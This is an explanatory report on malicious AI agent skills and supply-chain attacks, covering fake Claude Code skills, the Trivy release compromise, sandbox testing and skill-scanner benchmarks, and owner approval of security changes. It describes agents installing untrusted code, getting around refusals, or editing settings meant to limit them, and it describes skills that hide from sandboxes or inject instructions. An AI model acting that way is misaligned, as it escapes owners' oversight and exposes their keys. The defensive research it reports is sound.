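The attackers behind TrojanPony, a campaign the security company AIR disclosed on November 26, 2026, used a signed program without stealing the key used to sign it. According to Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, they had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills since July. The copies worked like the originals but included the genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ under a different name. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious component from the same folder. That component made Microsoft Defender ignore certain locations and installed a trojan that could download a credential stealer.

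The signature covered the updater, which nobody had altered, but not the component beside it. Anyone who checked only the updater, which started first, would have found a valid signature but learned nothing about that component.

A signature over the whole folder would have been more informative, because adding a file would have invalidated it. But the attackers could have signed the altered folder with their own key. The user would then have had to notice that the signer wasn't the skill's original author, and calling the skill an "improved" version could easily have explained the different name.

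ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports AIR's count of 487 public repositories containing the malware. Of these, 413 were forks, which are GitHub users' copies of someone else's project. Bots had made some of the forks, so the count is a poor guide to the number of victims. Another 20 were a real developer's projects, which the attackers had altered using a stolen access token, so even the account name was correct.

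None of the skills Zahn names posed as a security tool, so TrojanPony tests signatures rather than fake security tools. A fake scanner could use the same trick, and a component from a well-known company might make it look more trustworthy. On November 29, one of the malicious copies was still listed on skills.sh with passes from all three of the registry's scanning partners.

AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach* describes a separate, earlier attack on Notepad++. Attackers compromised the hosting behind its updates and could send selected organizations to a different download. The updater didn't properly verify what it received. For several versions, the project had also signed its releases with a certificate it had issued to itself, and the private key was in its public GitHub repository, so anyone could have produced a matching signature. Version 8.8.9 added proper checks.

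### When attackers control the release process

The malicious version of Trivy reached users through the scanner's own release process. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, says attackers obtained a powerful access token in late February 2026 by exploiting a misconfigured automation system. Aqua replaced its credentials on March 1 but missed some. On March 19 the attackers used an automated account to start a release. According to ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026), a new version label, v0.69.4, pointed to the attackers' code, and Trivy's automated workflows built it and published it through several channels.

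The malicious code never entered Trivy's main source branch. According to a copy of the security advisory at GCVE, the build process fetched the code while assembling the program. A developer who read the main branch before installing v0.69.4 would have found nothing wrong.

Trivy's users can check v0.69.2 with Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. But a release process that automatically signs whatever it builds will also sign a malicious build, and the signature will correctly show where the file came from. Something similar happened with Induc, malware that infected the computers of developers who used the Delphi programming language and added itself to the programs they built. Some developers then signed and shipped those programs. Kim and colleagues found Induc on 93,016 computers, only 180 of which belonged to developers.

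Signatures would have been more useful for Trivy's companion component. When the attackers redirected its version labels, they copied the authors' names, dates and messages from the original changes. They couldn't copy GitHub's signatures on those changes, so the forged versions were unsigned. A user who required signed changes could have caught this. But most build systems select the component only by its version label, and GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered labels.

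Pinning works better here. The user records the exact hash of the version they want instead of asking for a label such as "version 0.30". An attacker can move a label to different code but can't make that code produce the same hash. GCVE lists users who had pinned Trivy's container images by hash as unaffected. On March 22, the attackers published two more malicious images on Docker Hub, a registry for such images, and Socket then warned that labels there can be moved too.

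Pinning a version helps only if that version is safe. The malicious program was available for a little over three hours and the altered component for about twelve, and anyone who first pinned either one during those hours would have locked in the malware. Waiting a few days before adopting a new release reduces that risk but delays fixes. A pinned component can also still download the latest version of something else.

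| Case | Checking the signature | Pinning a known good hash |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus Security Pro | Passes, under a stolen name | No help, because the user never had a good version |
| TrojanPony | Passes for the updater, which is genuine | Protects users of the original skill, but not those who choose the copy |
| Trivy v0.69.4 | Passes if the release process signed it | Blocks it |
| Trivy's companion component | Fails if the user requires signed changes | Blocks it |

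### What exists for skills and MCP servers

Provenance is a verifiable record of who built a package, from which source and by what process. An ordinary signature doesn't identify the source. A provenance record for Trivy v0.69.4 would have listed the genuine release process, but it could also have listed the exact source version, and anyone who checked would have seen that this version wasn't on the main branch. Aqua said after the attack that it was adding provenance records to future releases.

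A transparency log is a public record of signatures that anyone can add to but nobody can quietly delete from. It lets developers see when someone else has used their key. Kim and colleagues proposed one for Windows software in 2017. Such a log might help, because five of the eight publishers of compromised certificates who replied to the researchers' inquiries hadn't known about the abuse.

Sigstore uses such a log. It also replaces the long-lived private key with a certificate that lasts only minutes and is tied to a developer's login or an automated build process. That leaves much less for a program like Fareit to steal, but an attacker who takes over the login or the build process can still sign. The software that checks signatures can also have flaws. In January 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22703 trivy* (2026) recorded a flaw in Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, which under certain conditions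 accepted any valid log entry as proof. The affected packages included Trivy, a security scanner.

MCP servers can use much of this already, because many are ordinary software packages or container images. Less of it is available for skills. The skill format doesn't require a signature, although a user who installs a skill from a code repository can pin it to an exact version.

In early 2026, within weeks of the first malicious skills, an account called eudaemon_0 published a popular post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, titled "The supply chain attack nobody is talking about: skill.md is an unsigned binary". BornAgainBeardy (2026), in *Moltbook Weekly*, recounts that another account, Rufio, had scanned 286 skills and found one that posed as a weather tool and stole credentials. eudaemon_0 called for signed manifests (lists of what a skill contains or needs), community audits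 and records of who had vouched for each skill.

It is uncertain whether an agent wrote the post, since a person can tell an agent what to publish. The digest describing the post is also presented as an agent's work. It reports more than 106,000 comments on the post but says the number may not be real. The post's argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. An agent will act on a SKILL.md file much as a computer runs a program, although the file isn't literally a binary, since anyone can open and read it.

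Unlike a signature, the proposed chain of vouching would record other people's judgment of the skill. It would need some defense against fake accounts that vouch for each other. Registries already have a similar problem with fake downloads and reviews.

Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* recommends cryptographic signatures for skills, plug-ins and connectors, so users can verify that a tool comes from a trusted, audited developer. It adds that signatures address only one class of risk. An agent whose tools all have valid signatures can still read a malicious message and use those tools to follow its instructions.

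### A signed skill that reads an unsigned page

Imagine a scanner skill with two files, SKILL.md and a scan script. SKILL.md directs the agent to read the latest detection rules from the publisher's website before each scan. The publisher makes a list, *M*, of the files' hashes and the skill's version number, and signs it:

*M* = [hash(SKILL.md), hash(scan script), version 1.4]

signature = Sign(private key, hash(*M*))

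On Monday everything is in order. On Thursday an attacker breaks into the website and adds a line to the rules so that the agent will treat every skill from a certain uploader as safe. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Item | In the signed list? | Monday's hash | Thursday's hash | Result on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL.md | Yes | 7c1e | 7c1e | Passes |
| Scan script | Yes | b290 | b290 | Passes |
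| Rules on the website | No | 4fa8 | e613 | Nobody checks |

The signature is still valid, and the agent follows the attacker's rule because the signed SKILL.md sent it to that page. AIR's landing-page skill had the same weakness. Li and colleagues note that a SKILL.md file may also direct the agent to run a bundled script that downloads and executes more code.

The publisher could add the hash of the rules to *M*. Thursday's page would then fail the check, but so would any honest update until the publisher released a new version of the skill. For a scanner that needs new rules every day, a separate signature on each set of rules is more practical:

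rules signature = Sign(private key, hash(rules, rules version, expiry date))

The public key for checking the rules has to be in the signed list. Otherwise, an attacker could put a new key on the website along with new rules. The rules need a version number and an expiry date because an old set still has a genuine signature, and an attacker could keep serving one that predates their malware. If the rules link to another page or download a program, the publisher's signature has to cover that content too. The private key must be kept off the web server, or an attacker who changes the rules there could also sign them.

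The agent's runtime should run the check before the text enters the model's context. If the skill's own script runs it, a malicious publisher can leave it out.

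## Can behavior tell a real defense from a false one?

Running a security tool can show whether it does harm and whether it protects anyone, which a signature can't. A tool can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Virus Shield did no harm beyond taking its buyers' money, but it protected nothing. The altered Trivy component still ran a real scan, so it would have passed a test of protection while it stole its users' keys. Testing for protection would have caught most rogue antivirus, including products that did little besides report infections that didn't exist.

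### Testing for harm

To test a skill for harm, researchers run it in a sandbox containing fake passwords and keys that a legitimate skill would not need to send anywhere. They give an agent a task that calls for the skill and record the files the agent reads, the commands it runs and the computers it contacts. Then they compare this record with the skill's stated purpose. For example, Liu and colleagues found a skill named math-calculator that opened a connection that would let an outsider control the computer, which arithmetic does not require.

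The record should come from the operating system, because the agent's own log can leave out what a command did. In an example from *AgentSpy* (2026), the log shows one successful tool call. The system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) show the same command opening a private key and then connecting to an outside server. Testers also have to separate the agent's statements from its recorded actions. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes another sandbox for skills, treats the agent's output as evidence but not as the final verdict. An agent's report that it refused or skipped a command doesn't establish that the behavior in question occurred. *MMSkillRisk* (2026), a test of 36 altered skills, likewise didn't count an agent's plans or claims of completion as evidence of an attack.

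Agents also read files and use the network on their own, so a suspicious action may have nothing to do with the skill. *SkillSentry* (2026) runs the agent on each task twice from the same starting point, once with the skill and once without. An action counts against the skill only if it succeeds, doesn't happen in the run without it, and falls outside the skill's advertised purpose.

### How researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills

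Liu and colleagues first searched the text and code of 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate three to five times with different inputs, in a container that held fake credentials. They looked for those credentials leaving the container, connections that the documentation didn't mention, hidden code that decoded itself, and unexpected use of administrator rights. 762 skills did at least one of these things. Two researchers then independently read the logs and code for all 762, and counted a skill as malicious only when both thought it was at least probably malicious.

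Comparing behavior with documentation was especially productive. In 115 of the 157 confirmed skills (73%), the researchers found capabilities that a reader couldn't have inferred from the description, most often undocumented network addresses.

The registries later removed all 157, which supports the verdicts. The researchers also report that 99.6% of their method's positive verdicts were correct, but that number is less informative because they measured it on malicious skills they had already confirmed and on harmless ones that had matched no suspicious pattern. Password managers and real security scanners would have been a harder test.

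Liu and colleagues reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they hadn't confirmed to see what they had missed. They judged that 93.2% contained malware waiting for a condition that the sandbox never met, 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If the 93.2% is right, about 3,850 dormant malicious skills escaped detection, roughly 25 times the number confirmed. But nobody saw those skills do harm. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own finding that most of the 605 skills they examined and didn't confirm were harmless tools. A random sample of 413 should have included about 60 of those 605, more than 30 of them harmless, but the reviewers counted only about 20 harmless tools in the whole sample.

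### Malicious skills with known behavior

Guo and colleagues built a large set of malicious skills with known behavior for testing scanners. A language model wrote 3,757 of them, drawing on real malware and known prompt injections. An agent then used each skill in a sandbox for up to six minutes, with a request that matched the skill's innocent description. Software compared the recorded system calls with the expected signs of an attack, such as a connection to a particular address, and a second language model assessed behavior that those signs didn't cover. The researchers kept the 3,214 skills that passed this check.

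Attacks carried by code passed 94.5% of the time and prompt injections 75.8%. The figure for prompt injections is less certain because an instruction that changes an agent's goals may leave no system calls to check, so the verdict depends on how the second model interprets the agent's reply. The researchers also accepted cases in which the agent recognized the injection and refused it. Their benchmark, MalSkillBench, also includes 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, which two researchers verified by reading them, and 27 samples from existing scanners' own tests.

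### A detector that follows the data

A sandbox can also serve as a routine check before installation. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that gives the agent a unique marker instead of the file's contents whenever it opens a sensitive file. The detector raises an alarm if data derived from the marker goes to a server that isn't on an approved list. It also raises one if the skill writes outside the folders it may change, or installs a program from an untrusted source.

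The detector caught 97% of the attacks in a benchmark and 87% of 622 malicious skills from ClawHub. It wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless samples, but that was three of only 150, made from 50 skills. Most of the ClawHub skills it missed did nothing in the sandbox, because the agent read the harmful instruction and didn't carry it out. Others needed a server that had gone offline or an account the researchers hadn't set up.

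Each check took about 153 seconds and used about 14,100 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), while Cisco's scanner took 21 seconds. At 153 seconds each, one machine could check about 560 skills a day, and Guo and colleagues put daily submissions on major platforms at more than 500. Checking all 64,000 skills that ClawHub held in May would have taken one machine nearly four months, or 100 machines a little over a day. That seems practical for a registry, but an impatient user might not wait two and a half minutes for every installation.

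### Testing for protection

To catch a scanner that does nothing, a tester needs samples with known answers.

For antivirus software, the simplest such sample is the EICAR test file, a harmless string of 68 characters that most products detect by convention. AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) explains that researchers created it in the early 1990s so that a help desk could read it to a customer over the telephone, and the customer could type it into a text file to see whether the antivirus reacted. Grooten (2018), in *Throwback Thursday*, writes that Virus Bulletin's test lab has a newly installed product scan this file as one of the lab's first steps.

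A reaction to the EICAR test file shows that the product is running. AMTSO warns that it doesn't show the product can detect any real virus. A fake antivirus could pass by recognizing the file's 68 characters and nothing else. Before 2003, a worm appeared that began with the same characters, and many genuine antivirus programs reported it as the harmless test file. EICAR then tightened the file's definition.

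A serious test needs many samples, including harmless ones. AV-Comparatives' *Android Test 2019* covered 250 security apps from Google Play, in a series that the Virus Shield case had inspired. The lab put each security app on its own phone, then tried to download, install and run 2,000 of the previous year's most common malicious apps, resetting the phone each time. It also tested the security apps on 100 popular, harmless apps.

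Only 80 of the 250 apps detected more than 30% of the malware without a false alarm. Another 138 failed, and the remaining 32 had disappeared from the store in the two months before the report. The 30% threshold was low, since AV-Comparatives expected any genuine product to detect 90% to 100% of such common malware, and 23 products detected all of it.

Testing with harmless apps as well as malware showed that security apps from 61 developers blocked almost everything except apps with names on an approved list, which included names used by Adobe and Facebook. Malware samples alone would not have revealed this. The security apps stopped plenty of malware, but would have let through a malicious app with a name that matched the list. Some developers hadn't put their own product on the list, so it reported itself as a threat. Other apps detected a handful of very old samples and approved anything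 that contained certain text, which AV-Comparatives thought would help them pass an app store's quick checks.

AV-Comparatives thought amateurs had made many of these apps. A failed protection test doesn't show whether the maker was incompetent or fraudulent, but the app's users are unprotected either way.

### A test for skill scanners

A registry could test skill scanners much the same way, using a labeled set of malicious and harmless skills that scanner developers never see. Secrecy matters because developers can easily do well on samples they chose themselves. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), for example, reports that its scanner caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones, all from the project's own test set. The paper acknowledges that harmless skills from real installations would be a harder test.

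The mix of samples can matter just as much. The table shows four scanners' results on all of MalSkillBench and on its 703 ClawHub skills. Guo and colleagues measured false alarms on 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills.

| Scanner | Detected, whole benchmark | Detected, ClawHub skills only | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
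| Snyk | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

VirusTotal looks excellent on the ClawHub skills because most of them delivered ordinary malware, which antivirus engines recognize. It missed nearly four in five attacks on the whole benchmark, which includes many prompt injections. A hidden set should therefore include attacks that are still rare as well as the ones criminals use now.

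The labels used to test scanners also need checking. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged 45 of 130 skills that researchers had classed as likely harmless. Most reviewers agreed with 74 of its 87 findings, though these were security weaknesses rather than deliberate attacks. In an earlier benchmark, two other scanners had false-alarm rates of 42.4% and 84.0% on likely harmless skills, but some of those alarms may also have pointed to real weaknesses. The registry would have to decide whether scanners should look only for malicious skills or also for careless ones.

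Each scanner would get a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, which mean little separately. A fake that calls everything clean gets 0% for both, and one that calls everything dangerous gets 100% for both. If a fake flags a random share of skills, both rates will be about equal to that share. Subtracting one from the other gives a simple score:

score = detection rate − false-alarm rate

A scanner that ignores its input will score about zero, no matter how often it flags a skill. With 200 malicious and 200 harmless skills, random guessing would score within 10 points of zero at least 95% of the time. On MalSkillBench, the full version of Sentry's scanner scores 75 points (98.4% of malicious skills detected minus 23.4% of harmless ones flagged), the highest of the tools that Guo and colleagues tested. Skill Security Scan detected 8.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 21.5% of the harmless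 ones, for a score of about −13. That is worse than random guessing, though it doesn't make the tool a fraud.

The set should also contain pairs, each made up of a harmless skill and a copy with one harmful step added. A working scanner should report the difference. In *RuntimeTickets* (2026), which used such pairs, Cisco's scanner stopped every altered skill that sent private data out, but it passed half of those that made destructive changes and all of those that suppressed safeguards. SkillSpector missed only one skill that suppressed safeguards, but it also blocked between 47% and 88% of the harmless versions, depending on the category, so it would have blocked many of the altered skills even without the harmful step.

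Simpler checks would expose the crudest fakes. Snyk showed with one malicious sample that Skill Defender could miss an attack. A tester can also give the scanner an empty folder and see whether it still reports 40 safe skills. The best check is to have the sandbox record which files the scanner opens. If the scanner reports on files that neither it nor the agent has opened, it hasn't scanned them.

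Some scanners send files to their developers' servers for analysis, so every test could reveal samples to the developers. The registry would have to replace the samples regularly to keep the set hidden from them.

### Telling a scanner from a thief

A security tool is harder to test for harm than a calculator, because real security tools also read sensitive files, hold threat patterns and contact update servers. Even skills with no security purpose can look suspicious. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that pattern-matching scanners may flag harmless documentation for its security vocabulary. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library in which 11 skills had at least one critical warning, and eight of them openly named a credential they used. The library's maintainers treat a warning about a skill that reads its own key and calls its own service as a standard false alarm.

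Access to a sensitive file is therefore a weak sign of theft. When Ji and colleagues had their detector classify actions without tracking where data went, false alarms rose from 2% to 16%, while detection hardly changed.

An example in *MalSkills* shows why the data a tool handles matters more than the actions it takes. A skill for troubleshooting remote access collects files into a diagnostic bundle and uploads it. Both steps are normal for a diagnostic tool, but this one includes the user's cloud credentials in the bundle. A fake security tool could upload credentials in the same way and call the bundle a security report.

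The two scanners in the next table are invented, but a sandbox could record every difference between them. Each claims to check 40 installed skills for malware and the computer for exposed passwords. One of the 40 skills is malicious, and the sandbox has a planted key in an unprotected file.

| | Genuine scanner | Fake scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files opened | The file with the planted key | The same file, plus the browser's saved logins |
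| Skill folders opened | 40 | 2 |
| Threat patterns in its own files | 1,200 | 1,200, copied from the genuine scanner |
| Servers contacted | The update server named in its documentation | An update server and an undocumented address |
| Data sent | 1 KB, including its version number | 60 KB, including the planted key |
| Data received | A new threat list | A new threat list and a program |
| Other protection | Left running | A request to turn off another scanner |
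| Report | One malicious skill and one exposed key | "No threats found" |

Both scanners have threat patterns, and both open the file with the key. A scanner that looks for exposed passwords has to open files that might contain them, but it can report a file's name without sending the key anywhere. The fake scanner's upload is therefore not explained by scanning. The fake scanner also opened only two folders, so it can't have checked 40 skills.

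The destination is strong evidence when a planted key goes to an address that the documentation doesn't mention. It is weaker evidence when a scanner openly uploads files for analysis, because the sandbox can't show what happens to them afterward. The amount of data sent is useful mainly when it is large. An unexplained 60 KB upload is worth investigating, but a small upload proves very little because it could still contain an access key.

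A request to turn off other protection is probably more suspicious from a skill scanner than from an antivirus program, because skill scanners can read the same folder without conflict, while antivirus programs that intercept the same files can interfere with each other. A skill scanner's request that other scanners skip its own folder is weaker evidence of a fake, since a genuine scanner may also have reason to make it.

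### What a test can miss

A sandbox shows only what a skill did during the test. Stealth Ops, one of the skills that Liu and colleagues studied, downloaded more malware only if it had administrator rights, the computer's name suggested a production machine and it was outside working hours. Two other skills waited for a codeword. Testers can change the clock, rename the computer and run the skill again, but they may still miss the trigger. If a skill acts on only one day in 30, there is about a 71% chance that ten runs set to random dates will all miss it.

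A sandbox test can also miss an attack because the agent is cautious. If the agent refuses a malicious instruction, the sandbox records nothing, but a less careful agent might follow it on a user's computer. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special test agent that carries out every instruction. They also warn that a malicious skill may behave well when it detects a sandbox, and no number of runs can rule that out.

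A good result also applies only to the version tested. Ji and colleagues propose recording a skill's hash when it is scanned and checking the hash before each use, but they note that this would break skills that update themselves. A registry could let threat lists change freely and require a new test only when the program or its instructions change, but a malicious publisher could then use the list to exempt certain skills.

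Other instructions do harm only in certain circumstances. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a presentation skill with a mandatory "backup" step that sends the finished file to an outside server. This step exposes nothing of value in a test with made-up slides, but it is a serious leak if the slides contain a company's unpublished results. A legitimate backup service might send the file in exactly the same way. Another skill in Liu and colleagues' study told the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of emails, which would have had no effect in a sandbox without an email account.

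A rule to trust every skill from one uploader, like the one in the earlier signed-scanner example, could also pass a sandbox test. The rule would have no effect until a skill from that uploader arrived, and that skill, rather than the rule, would steal the files.

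## How should an agent be allowed to improve its own security?

Sandbox tests can miss a fake security tool, so an owner shouldn't rely on testing alone. The safest arrangement is probably to let the agent inspect its settings and propose changes, while a person or program outside its control approves any new software or access.

### One request, handled two ways

Suppose an owner tells an OpenClaw agent to "make yourself secure". The agent can run commands, and its computer holds keys to the owner's email, code and cloud accounts.

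A careless agent takes this as a request to install something. It searches for a scanner and picks ClawHub's *skill-guard w Snyk Agent Scan*, the wrapper described earlier. Despite Snyk's name in the title, an account called firefrog-pepe published the skill, which it adapted from another user's work. The skill needs a Snyk access token and a program called uv, which its instructions install by running a script directly from the internet. Nothing suggests that this skill is malicious, but if it were, the agent would already have run a stranger's code in an environment that holds the owner's keys, and the owner would find out only afterward, if at all.

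A more careful agent first uses what is already on the computer. OpenClaw has a built-in security audit that looks for weak settings. OpenClaw says it warns about problems such as short access tokens and sandbox settings that do nothing because the sandbox is off. According to a copy of the documentation kept by the openskynet project, the audit can also make some repairs, such as tightening file permissions and hiding sensitive text in logs. It doesn't replace keys, disable tools or remove skills.

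The agent runs the audit without the automatic repairs, checks which keys it has used, and sends the owner a report. The findings here are invented:

| Finding | Proposed change | What might break | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other accounts on the computer can read the stored keys | Tighten the file's permissions | Another program that reads the file | Restore the old permissions |
| The agent answers any group chat | Answer only listed groups | Requests from new groups | Add the group to the list |
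| The sandbox is set up but off | Turn it on | Skills that need outside files | Turn it off |
| The agent hasn't used its cloud key for six months | Delete the key | A job that runs once a year | Issue a new key |

The agent then waits for the owner's decision. The owner might approve the first three changes but keep the cloud key, because an annual backup needs it and the agent couldn't have known that. None of the four changes involves a download, so they give a fake security tool no chance to be installed.

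### The order of decisions

The owner may still want something the audit doesn't provide, such as a scan of every new skill. The questions below start with the easiest to answer, and the early ones can be enough to decide before the agent looks at any software from an unknown source.

1. **Can the owner meet the goal by removing access or changing a setting?** An agent that isn't allowed to install skills has little need for a skill scanner.
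2. **Is a new tool needed?** The runtime or the registry may already do the job.
3. **Is the tool on a list that the owner or organization chose in advance?** If not, the agent can suggest adding it, but can't install it as part of the same task.
4. **Do the publisher, version and hash match the list?** If the list names Snyk as the publisher, firefrog-pepe's skill fails here.
5. **Has this version passed tests for both harm and protection?**
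6. **What is the least access it can run with?** A skill scanner has to read skill folders, but it doesn't need the owner's email.
7. **Who approves it?** It should be someone other than the agent that proposed it.
8. **How can the owner undo it?** If nobody can answer this, the agent shouldn't install the tool yet.

An agent can't answer any of these questions from the tool's own text. In one test from *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, a skill's documentation included the claim that the skill was "pre-approved" and didn't need a scan. An agent with a list of approved skills can check that claim against the list.

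Approval should cover an exact version. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the agent carries out. Li and colleagues suggest tying approval to a skill's hash, but acknowledge that the owner would then have to approve every update. As a compromise, they suggest asking again only when an update changes more than a set amount. This saves time, but a single added sentence can make a skill malicious.

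Undoing an installation takes more than deleting the tool, since a skill may have changed the agent's memory or settings. Claude Code keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, according to Anthropic, but newer backups may have replaced the clean one by the time the owner notices a bad change. Li and colleagues also recommend checksums on memory and configuration files, which would reveal unauthorized changes. If the tool could read any keys, the owner has to replace those too.

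### Why the proposer shouldn't approve

An agent that proposes a scanner has usually read the seller's description of it. If that description persuaded the agent to propose the scanner, it will probably persuade the agent to approve it too, so asking the same agent twice adds little. The approver should work from different evidence, such as the list and the test results.

The approval rules also have to be stored where the agent can't edit them. An advisory in OSV, a database of software vulnerabilities, describes versions of OpenClaw in which a compromised model could change the settings meant to limit it. OpenClaw fixed this by listing the settings an agent may change, instead of trying to list all those it may not.

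Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a stronger separation for organizations that use Claude Code. An administrator's policy overrides almost all user and project settings, and Claude Code doesn't treat Windows settings as an administrator's if an ordinary user can edit them. This works less well if the agent has administrator rights, as on the computers SlowMist wrote its guide for, because the agent could rewrite a policy file stored on the computer.

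### Checking an alarm through another channel

IE Defender fooled people because the scheme that infected their computers also sold them the fix. An agent can avoid this trap by never using the links, tools or instructions in a security warning to check whether the warning is true.

Suppose a web page warns that the agent's runtime has a critical flaw and offers a patch. The agent should leave the patch alone, look for an advisory at the runtime maker's address, which it already has, and compare the affected versions with its own. If the flaw is real, the agent loses a few minutes but can fix it with the maker's update. It also avoids the offered patch if the warning is false. Checking a second source helps only if the attacker can't write to that source too. In the FakeGit campaign, for instance, an agent that checked one copied listing against another would have found that they agreed.

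Legitimate security tools also raise false alarms. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, a commercial content filter flagged the skill scanner as an attempted prompt injection, which stopped the scanner from working. An agent that trusted the filter might have removed a real defense.

### How well do people review requests?

People review permission requests poorly when an agent makes too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks with an agent. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

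A separate model that checks each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the model missed, so using both would have stopped 943. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic was also arguing for a switch to the automatic checker. The commands in the test were obviously dangerous, whereas a request to install a fake scanner could look ordinary to both a person and a model.

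Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

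*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval requests usually show a command and not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that requests show whether the user can reverse an action. It also warns that agents look for another route after a refusal. An owner who rejects one scanner should therefore say whether the agent may look for a different one.

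Grouping proposed security changes into one report may work better than asking the user to approve each one separately. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read plans. A report with four proposed changes is more like a plan than a series of individual requests.

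Standing rules can also cut the number of requests, but only if people are willing to write rules that allow or block actions without asking. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent tried seven actions nobody had requested, such as adding travel insurance to a trip. People who reviewed every action blocked about 60% of these. People who wrote rules beforehand blocked about 40%, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, since Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Still, an allowlist could fail in the same way if unlisted tools trigger another request instead of being refused.

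### Controls already in use

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* tested whether an organization could build protection into an agent's runtime and give everyone the same version. The controls included a skill scanner, a sandbox enforced by the operating system, and rules that blocked certain commands. The researcher ran 23 tests, six of them about skills, and gave half a point for partial successes.

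| Agent | Skill tests, before → after | All tests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.3% → 100% | 60.9% → 87.0% |
| Codex | 16.7% → 75.0% | 45.7% → 69.6% |
| Pi | 58.3% → 100% | 52.3% → 78.3% |

These results show that the controls can work, but not how often they would stop a real attacker. Six tests is a small number, and the written criteria for most of the skill tests required the agent to run the scanner, so an agent without one couldn't meet them. The blocking rules were also weaker than the sandbox, because an agent could get around them by performing the same action in a different way.

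The finished package can be installed with one command that downloads and runs a script. This is convenient for an organization that has already vetted the package, but an agent that found it through a search should ask the same eight questions about it as about any other tool.

Large platforms now offer their own allowlists. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) announced a preview setting that lets companies restrict its Copilot agent to plug-ins from marketplaces they name. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* describes a similar list for Claude and a process for administrators to review plug-ins that employees submit. Neither page gives figures on how many malicious tools the lists have stopped.

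Anthropic's list doesn't apply to marketplaces that people added before the list existed, or to plug-ins they upload as files, though an administrator can turn off such uploads. Administrators can also make a plug-in compulsory, so that its code runs on employees' computers and they can't disable it in Claude Code. That is useful for a real scanner, but an administrator who was fooled into requiring a fake one would spread it to everybody.

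### What the controls cost

The most visible drawback is delay. In the tests of built-in controls, requests took between 1 minute 49 seconds and 8 minutes 13 seconds with a skill scan, and 18 to 30 seconds without one. Waiting for a person can take hours.

Limiting access takes work too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. The work can be worthwhile. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that permission requests fell by 84% when sandboxed actions could run without approval. But the sandbox protects the owner only if it is set up correctly.

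People who find security controls tiresome tend to weaken them. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

If an agent discovers overnight that one of its skills is sending keys to a stranger, waiting until morning for approval could be disastrous. The owner can prepare by letting the agent make certain changes immediately, such as disabling the skill or cutting its own network access, while still requiring approval for anything that adds software or permissions. A false alarm could still lead the agent to shut down something important, so the changes allowed without approval should be easy to reverse and should not include turning off another security tool.

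### Curated lists or open registries?

Trail of Bits favors curated lists. Its best argument is that an attacker can keep adjusting a malicious skill until it gets past the scanners. It also recommends controlling who can add or update tools. Trail of Bits maintains a curated collection itself, so it has some stake in the question.

The best argument for open registries with better scanning is that there are too many submissions for people to review by hand. Li and colleagues make this point and call for automated checks that combine code analysis, sandbox tests and provenance. They consider curated registries practical today, but as an additional channel. Curators may never notice useful tools from unknown developers, and they make mistakes, as when maintainers accepted AIR's landing-page skill.

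The case for a list seems stronger for security tools than for other skills. An owner needs perhaps one good skill scanner, so a short list would limit them little. Someone who wants a skill for an obscure file format, however, may find nothing on it. Owners could require the list for security tools and for any agent that holds valuable keys, and let an agent in an empty sandbox try anything in the registry. A new scanner that does well in the sandbox could be considered for the list.
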